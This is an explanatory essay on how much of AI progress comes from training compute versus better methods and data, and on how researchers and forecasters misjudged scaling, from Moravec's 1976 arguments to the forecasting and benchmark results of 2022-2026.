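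Careful filtering may also help large models less. A small model has room for only the best text, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text and needs far more text overall. If the filter is too strict, the developer has to repeat the same text many times, which usually works less well than training on a larger, lower-quality collection. Forethought cites research in which filtering improved small models but harmed models trained with enough compute.

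Some of the gain attributed to data comes from compute that estimates of training compute usually leave out. DistilBERT, for example, was distilled from a larger model and kept 97% of that model's performance with 3% of the training compute. The apparent 30-fold gain in efficiency excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but does much less to create new ones.

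### Progress without much larger training runs

Ho also notes that models improved greatly over the previous year although training compute grew little. Methods whose benefits depend on larger training runs can't explain this. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months OpenAI's progress came from what it did after pre-training. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pre-training run, disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the release added to doubts about scaling inside AI companies.

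This is strong evidence against measuring progress by the size of pre-training runs, but weaker evidence against crediting compute in general, because SemiAnalysis attributes much of the improvement to more compute for reinforcement learning. Companies also used more compute to produce each answer.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the compute that went into the base model. The model learns from its successful attempts, so it has to succeed occasionally from the start. If it solves a problem once in a million tries, a developer must run about a million attempts to get one useful example, compared with about ten if it succeeds once in ten tries. Millidge likewise thinks reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to get some answers right without it. The same method might have been nearly worthless with GPT-2.

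Patel and Han see a similar relationship in pre-training. They think newer model designs were valuable mainly for making more compute usable, rather than for saving it. As networks get larger and runs longer, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and each step can take too long. Many innovations solve these problems without reducing the number of FLOP needed for a given loss, so they count for little or nothing in efficiency estimates. Without these innovations, a developer with a thousand times as much compute might have been unable to use it.

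### Compute for finding better methods

Compute also improves methods because researchers need it to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training whose results didn't go directly into a product. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

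Some experiments have to be large because small ones can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, a method whose advantage grows with compute may look no better than a well-tuned older method in a small test, and researchers may drop it. With more compute, the advantage becomes obvious. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, so someone would almost certainly have discovered the transformer by now if it hadn't been found earlier.

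We can estimate how much credit compute deserves for better methods with a rule from economics that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI research. If a company spends its budget as efficiently as possible, each input's share of the spending equals its share of the contribution to output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the rest and the same proportions hold for research, compute deserves about two-thirds of the credit for better methods. If methods improve 3x a year and training compute grows 5x, counting that credit raises compute's share of total progress from 59% to 86%.

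That calculation is only an illustration. Companies may not spend efficiently, and some of the remaining cost was for final training runs and other things besides experiments. It also assumes that companies can buy researchers' ideas like any other input. More compute lets a company test more ideas, but researchers still have to think of them, and a company with poor ideas can waste any amount of compute.

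It is also hard to separate people's contribution to progress from that of compute using historical data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff at the leading companies grows 2x to 3x a year, and they assume that compute for experiments grows about 3x a year. When two inputs grow at nearly the same rate, the data look much the same whichever one produced the progress. Whitfill and a colleague tried to use differences in the prices of researchers and compute to measure how well one can substitute for the other, but the results were inconclusive.

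It is also becoming harder to separate researchers from compute, because AI agents now do part of the research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for the company's own programming had grown 100-fold in six months. If an agent finds a better training method, that counts as algorithmic progress, even though compute ran both the agent and its experiments.

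Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure compute's contribution to progress by randomly giving some research teams more people and others more compute. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both.

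## How researchers misjudged the effect of compute

Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford University, argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that AI was making disappointing progress because its computers were about a million times too weak. Others made similar arguments over the next 45 years, usually to sceptical colleagues. The sceptics were right about some things, and the believers also made mistakes.

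### Moravec's million-fold shortfall

Moravec estimated that the human visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image, and that it processes ten images a second. The PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image of a million pixels. To match the visual system, the PDP-10 would have had to be 1.6 million times as fast.

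He compared AI with aviation. An aircraft with a weak engine flies only if its designers get every detail right, but "with enough power anything will fly". Engineers can then improve the design by experiment. Faster computers would likewise let AI researchers test methods that were too slow to try.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned reply from the same month, expresses doubt that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. Its file name contains the initials of John McCarthy, the head of Moravec's laboratory. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. So if researchers already knew a brute-force method for vision, they could have demonstrated it on a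 single picture. The reply still agrees that the quickest route to AI might include a million-fold increase in power.

Moravec had estimated that running a mind would take the speed of a million PDP-10s, or about 10¹² instructions per second. Each of the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 could do slightly more arithmetic per second than that, but nobody had human-level AI. The speed needed to run a mind is a poor guide to the compute needed to train one. At 10¹² operations per second, training GPT-3 would take about 10,000 years.

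### The bitter lesson and a reply

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI that general methods able to use more computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the task. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks then beat the statistical models.

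Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of relying on human knowledge because they work as if the available computation were constant. That is almost true over a single project, and adding human knowledge is the quickest way to get better results in that time. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget buys about 2.8 times as much after three years but about 1,000 times as much after twenty. By then, a method that can't use the extra compute has fallen far behind those that can.

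*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues that scaling up compute and data isn't enough. That is a good answer to some of Sutton's admirers, but Sutton didn't claim that scaling was enough. He recommends two methods, search and learning, and people still have to invent good versions of them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he argued that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than become less important. People designed convolutional networks so that the networks wouldn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also chose the training method and labelled the data. Brooks added that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, which he considered unsustainable, and that chips were improving more slowly. He wrote that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a single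 chip going from one year to twenty.

Brooks was right about human ingenuity, since better designs and data have greatly reduced the compute needed for a given result. He was too pessimistic about hardware. Between Nvidia's V100 in 2017 and its Rubin chip in 2026, the 16-bit speed of a single chip rose 32-fold, doubling every 1.8 years. The largest training runs did become too expensive for universities, but companies kept paying for them.

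### The scaling hypothesis

After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described a strong and a weak version of the case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train larger networks on more varied data for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, compute is essential but researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of intelligence.

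Gwern supports the strong version by arguing that a language model would need to understand what a person understands to predict text as well as a person does. A model can quickly learn spelling, common words and some grammar. Its remaining errors depend increasingly on facts and reasoning, but they barely affect the loss. For example, a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always chooses correctly, though any reader would notice the difference.

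He had doubted this argument himself because it doesn't show that anyone could build such a model in practice. The necessary training text might not exist, or the model might have to be impossibly large. He changed his mind when GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, still showed the expected gains. He had thought returns would start to fade at around 100 billion. He knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do.

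The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) was less impressed, calling GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2", which was a fair description of its design. A later post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, that they would remain weak at abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. So the prediction about reasoning was badly wrong for AI in general. But the best models by then also relied on reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, so their success doesn't prove that a larger GPT-3 would have been enough.

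Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, says he reached a similar view at OpenAI in 2017. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he recalls a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that clever techniques matter much less than seven basic factors. Despite the memo's name, the amount of compute is only one of them. The others are the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that can keep driving improvement, and two factors that keep the calculations numerically stable.

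Amodei gave this account nine years after writing the memo, and it may owe something to hindsight. He says GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI didn't publish GPT-1 until June 2018. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* nevertheless accepts that he isn't rewriting history, and his 2018 work on compute trends shows that he took the subject seriously early. Still, he remembers giving the idea roughly a 50% chance of being right in 2019.

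Patel also asked Amodei about an objection that Patel attributes to Sutton, a sceptic of language models. The objection is that a system which learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, so companies may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agrees that this is puzzling, because models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than any person sees. He suggests that training partly does what evolution did for the human brain.

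### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. The survey took place in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT was released.

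One statement in the survey was that, given the compute and data that could come to exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of ..." would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% of respondents agreed, though on average they had predicted that 47% would. This was the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey.

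Later progress doesn't refute the other 83% if the statement is taken literally. The statement covers any important problem, so a single exception would make it false, and its deadline is the end of the century. It also covers only techniques that were already established in 2022. Developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, which trains models to reason at length, so someone who disagreed because AI would need new methods can fairly claim to have been right.

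Half of the respondents also thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure based on linguistic theory. Slightly more than half thought it would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, such as a universal grammar. The models people now use for translation, conversation and programming became useful without either.

Most respondents (72%) also agreed with the statement "Currently, the field focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models". This is an opinion about priorities, so a person could hold it and still expect larger models to work very well. Those who agreed also tended to think that private firms had too much influence (correlation of 0.43) and that the carbon footprint of training was a major concern (0.38).

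Only about 5% of the researchers who qualified responded. Almost three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities, Americans were overrepresented, and more than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter. The exact percentages may therefore be off, but only an extreme bias could have made a majority appear as 17%.

### Forecasts and results

Forecasts of test results are easier to score than opinions about scaling. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best AI results on four tests as of 30 June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their predictions with the actual results.

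| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far outside the range that forecasters considered likely. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which explains part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected group, to forecast the 2026 MATH result without that limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

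Timing made the error on MATH look larger. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts closed. If they had closed a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, and experts in fields such as AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to AI doing as well as it did.

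| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Some superforecasters may not have been following the field. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) notes that in the first round they gave a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024. Google's model reached 50.3% at about the time they answered.

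Surveys of AI researchers show a similar change in expectations. Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060, only a year earlier than in a 2016 survey. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date became 2047, 13 years earlier. But when Grace's team asked in 2023 when all occupations would be fully automatable, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Because the answers depend so much on the wording, they are better evidence of researchers' changing mood than of when machines will reach either milestone.

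By 2025, at least some forecasters were doing much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress. These are their median forecasts for the end of that year:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
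| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were most wrong about revenue, even though they expected more from AI than most people did. The three companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many forecasters expected it to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Part of the reason for the error is that the starting figure was several months old.

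### Whether forecasters underestimated compute

These forecasts were mostly about progress rather than compute. A forecast of progress can be too low because developers use more compute than expected, because each increase in compute achieves more than expected, or because somebody finds a better method.

The 2022 result on MMLU came mainly from a better method. It matches the score of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained with only about twice as much compute as GPT-3 but scored 24 points higher than GPT-3's 44%. Doubling the compute can't explain most of that gain, so the forecasters had mainly underestimated how much developers could improve training, for example by using more text for a given size of model.

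On the MATH benchmark, compute and better methods worked together. Google started with PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that scored 8.8%. Further training on mathematical text produced Minerva, which scored 33.6%. The score rose to 50.3% when Google had Minerva attempt each problem many times and took its most common answer. A version with only 8 billion parameters reached 25.4% with the same methods. Size alone had therefore achieved little, but it roughly doubled the score when combined with these methods.

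The following year offers a clearer case of underestimating scale. GPT-4, which took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, set the MMLU record at 86.4% without special training for the test. The result fell at the 66th percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had registered. He concluded that the gain came mainly from scaling up, and that he had probably underestimated its effect slightly. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted much too low a score. On MATH, the record rose to 69.6%, but Steinhardt had expected only about 6 points from a larger and better-trained model. He thinks much of the rest of the gain came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions.

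### Why so many expected less

Hestness and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it was "widely believed" that larger models and training sets improve accuracy, but few researchers expected the improvement to go so far.

Researchers probably misjudged the effect of compute because small experiments gave misleading results. Amodei recalls that language models before GPT-2 trained on narrow collections of text, such as about a billion words of fiction. As these models got better at predicting those texts, they didn't improve much at other tasks. Models began to generalise only when OpenAI trained them on a broad selection of web pages. Gwern describes the same pattern in video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Large experiments could also mislead, as when the biggest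 network in the early GPU experiments did worse than a smaller one.

A sceptic could therefore have reasoned well from the available evidence. To get better evidence, someone had to pay for a large experiment before knowing whether it would work. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the ideas already existed but researchers had lacked data, compute and, finally, "conviction".

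Most researchers couldn't have run such experiments anyway. In Moravec's day, users shared a laboratory's computer and wrote in slow, convenient programming languages, which by his estimate could leave each person with a thousandth of its power. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, adds that the computers in advanced AI and robotics systems stayed at about a million instructions per second for several decades, so researchers had little chance to learn what faster machines would do. Later, GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, by an estimate Gwern cites, far beyond most university budgets.

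Lack of access may also have given people a reason to dislike scaling. In the 2022 survey, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of industry respondents. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec suspected another motive. He thought researchers avoided saying that their computers were far too weak because funders might then decide that AI was impractical.

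People are also bad at imagining exponential growth. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a series of rapidly growing numbers and found that they grossly underestimated the growth. This fits Sutton's account of researchers who treat compute as constant, but it doesn't explain the error on MATH. Hypermind's forecasters expected progress there to speed up, predicting scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. They were mainly wrong about when the jump would come. The revenue forecasters also assumed exponential growth but chose too low a rate.

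Academic rewards probably played a part too. A new design gives a researcher a paper and a reputation, while a larger version of somebody else's design may look like mere engineering. Sutton writes that building human knowledge into a system is "personally satisfying". MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything* credits its title phrase to Samuel Albanie, who spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021, a simpler system trained with far more compute outperformed them.

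Such stories are weak evidence about a whole field, and the 2022 survey complicates the explanation. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues supported scaling. If researchers had found it embarrassing to support scaling, respondents would probably have thought that few of their colleagues did.

Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers behind the survey, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that researchers were so keen to resist hype that they often made AI look weaker than it was. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Later papers cited this as a weakness of current AI, although newer models did much better on the same test. Researchers who relied on such papers would have had an outdated picture of the technology,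 which could explain why new results kept surprising people who read the literature carefully. Bowman didn't measure how much this lowered anyone's expectations.

### Forecasts that came too early

Moravec himself expected too much too soon. In 1976, he predicted that the cost of computing would fall 1,000-fold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy hardware equal to a human brain by 1986. Computers became only about 64 times as powerful in that decade, according to the growth rates he gave in 1998. By then he had also raised his estimate of the brain's speed a hundredfold, to about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

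His later forecast was much better. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. Nvidia's H100, which customers can rent for about $2 an hour, has a peak speed almost ten times as high. But this confirms only the hardware forecast, since nobody knows whether his estimate of the brain's speed is right.

Other forecasts treated one task as if it were a whole job. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work includes much more than finding abnormalities in images.

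Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He now says this happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but stresses that writing 90% of the lines isn't the same as doing 90% of a programmer's work. The predicted date was still too early for the software industry as a whole, because most companies take time to change how they work.

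Gwern's predictions about scaling were sometimes too cautious and sometimes too optimistic. In 2020, he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off a race to build larger models, but companies soon began one. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he predicted that technology giants would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, since ChatGPT appeared within months and competitors followed. He also expected the largest vision models to resist deliberately misleading images without further research, but nobody had shown that they did by 2025. Steinhardt's forecasters had also been too optimistic about this problem. Scaling has helped with some problems more than others, and its believers can overlook the exceptions.

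### Claims that scaling had ended

In November 2024, Reuters reported that the gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off, according to Sutskever, who by then had left OpenAI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote that they had reached the point of diminishing returns. A month later, Sutskever told a conference that pre-training as the field knew it would end because compute was growing but "we have but one internet". The doubts returned in 2025 after the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 and a mixed reception for GPT-5. That August, *The New Yorker* ran an article by Cal Newport titled *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

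AI got much better after the reports of late 2024, so anyone who took them to mean that it had stopped improving was wrong within months. METR found that the 50% time horizon of the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in results published in November 2026. Epoch AI's capability index showed no slowdown by June 2026.

The narrower claim about pre-training holds up better, since OpenAI's reasoning models improved greatly without a larger base model. Sutskever expected the field to look for new methods, and it had already begun to find some. He had never said that AI would stop improving. Many headline writers missed this distinction, as did people who replied by treating every later success as proof that larger pre-training runs still worked as before.

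The scaling laws predict only a modest gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and users used to reasoning models could easily find such a gain disappointing. GPT-4.5 therefore doesn't show that the laws had failed. The cost of the next tenfold increase was a better reason for companies to put their compute elsewhere, such as into reinforcement learning, where large increases were still cheap.

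Companies haven't given up on pre-training. Amodei said in the 2026 interview that it was "continuing to give us gains" and that reinforcement learning was now scaling in the same way. He had an interest in saying so, because Anthropic was raising and spending billions of dollars on compute, and the company hasn't published the measurements that would let others check his claims.
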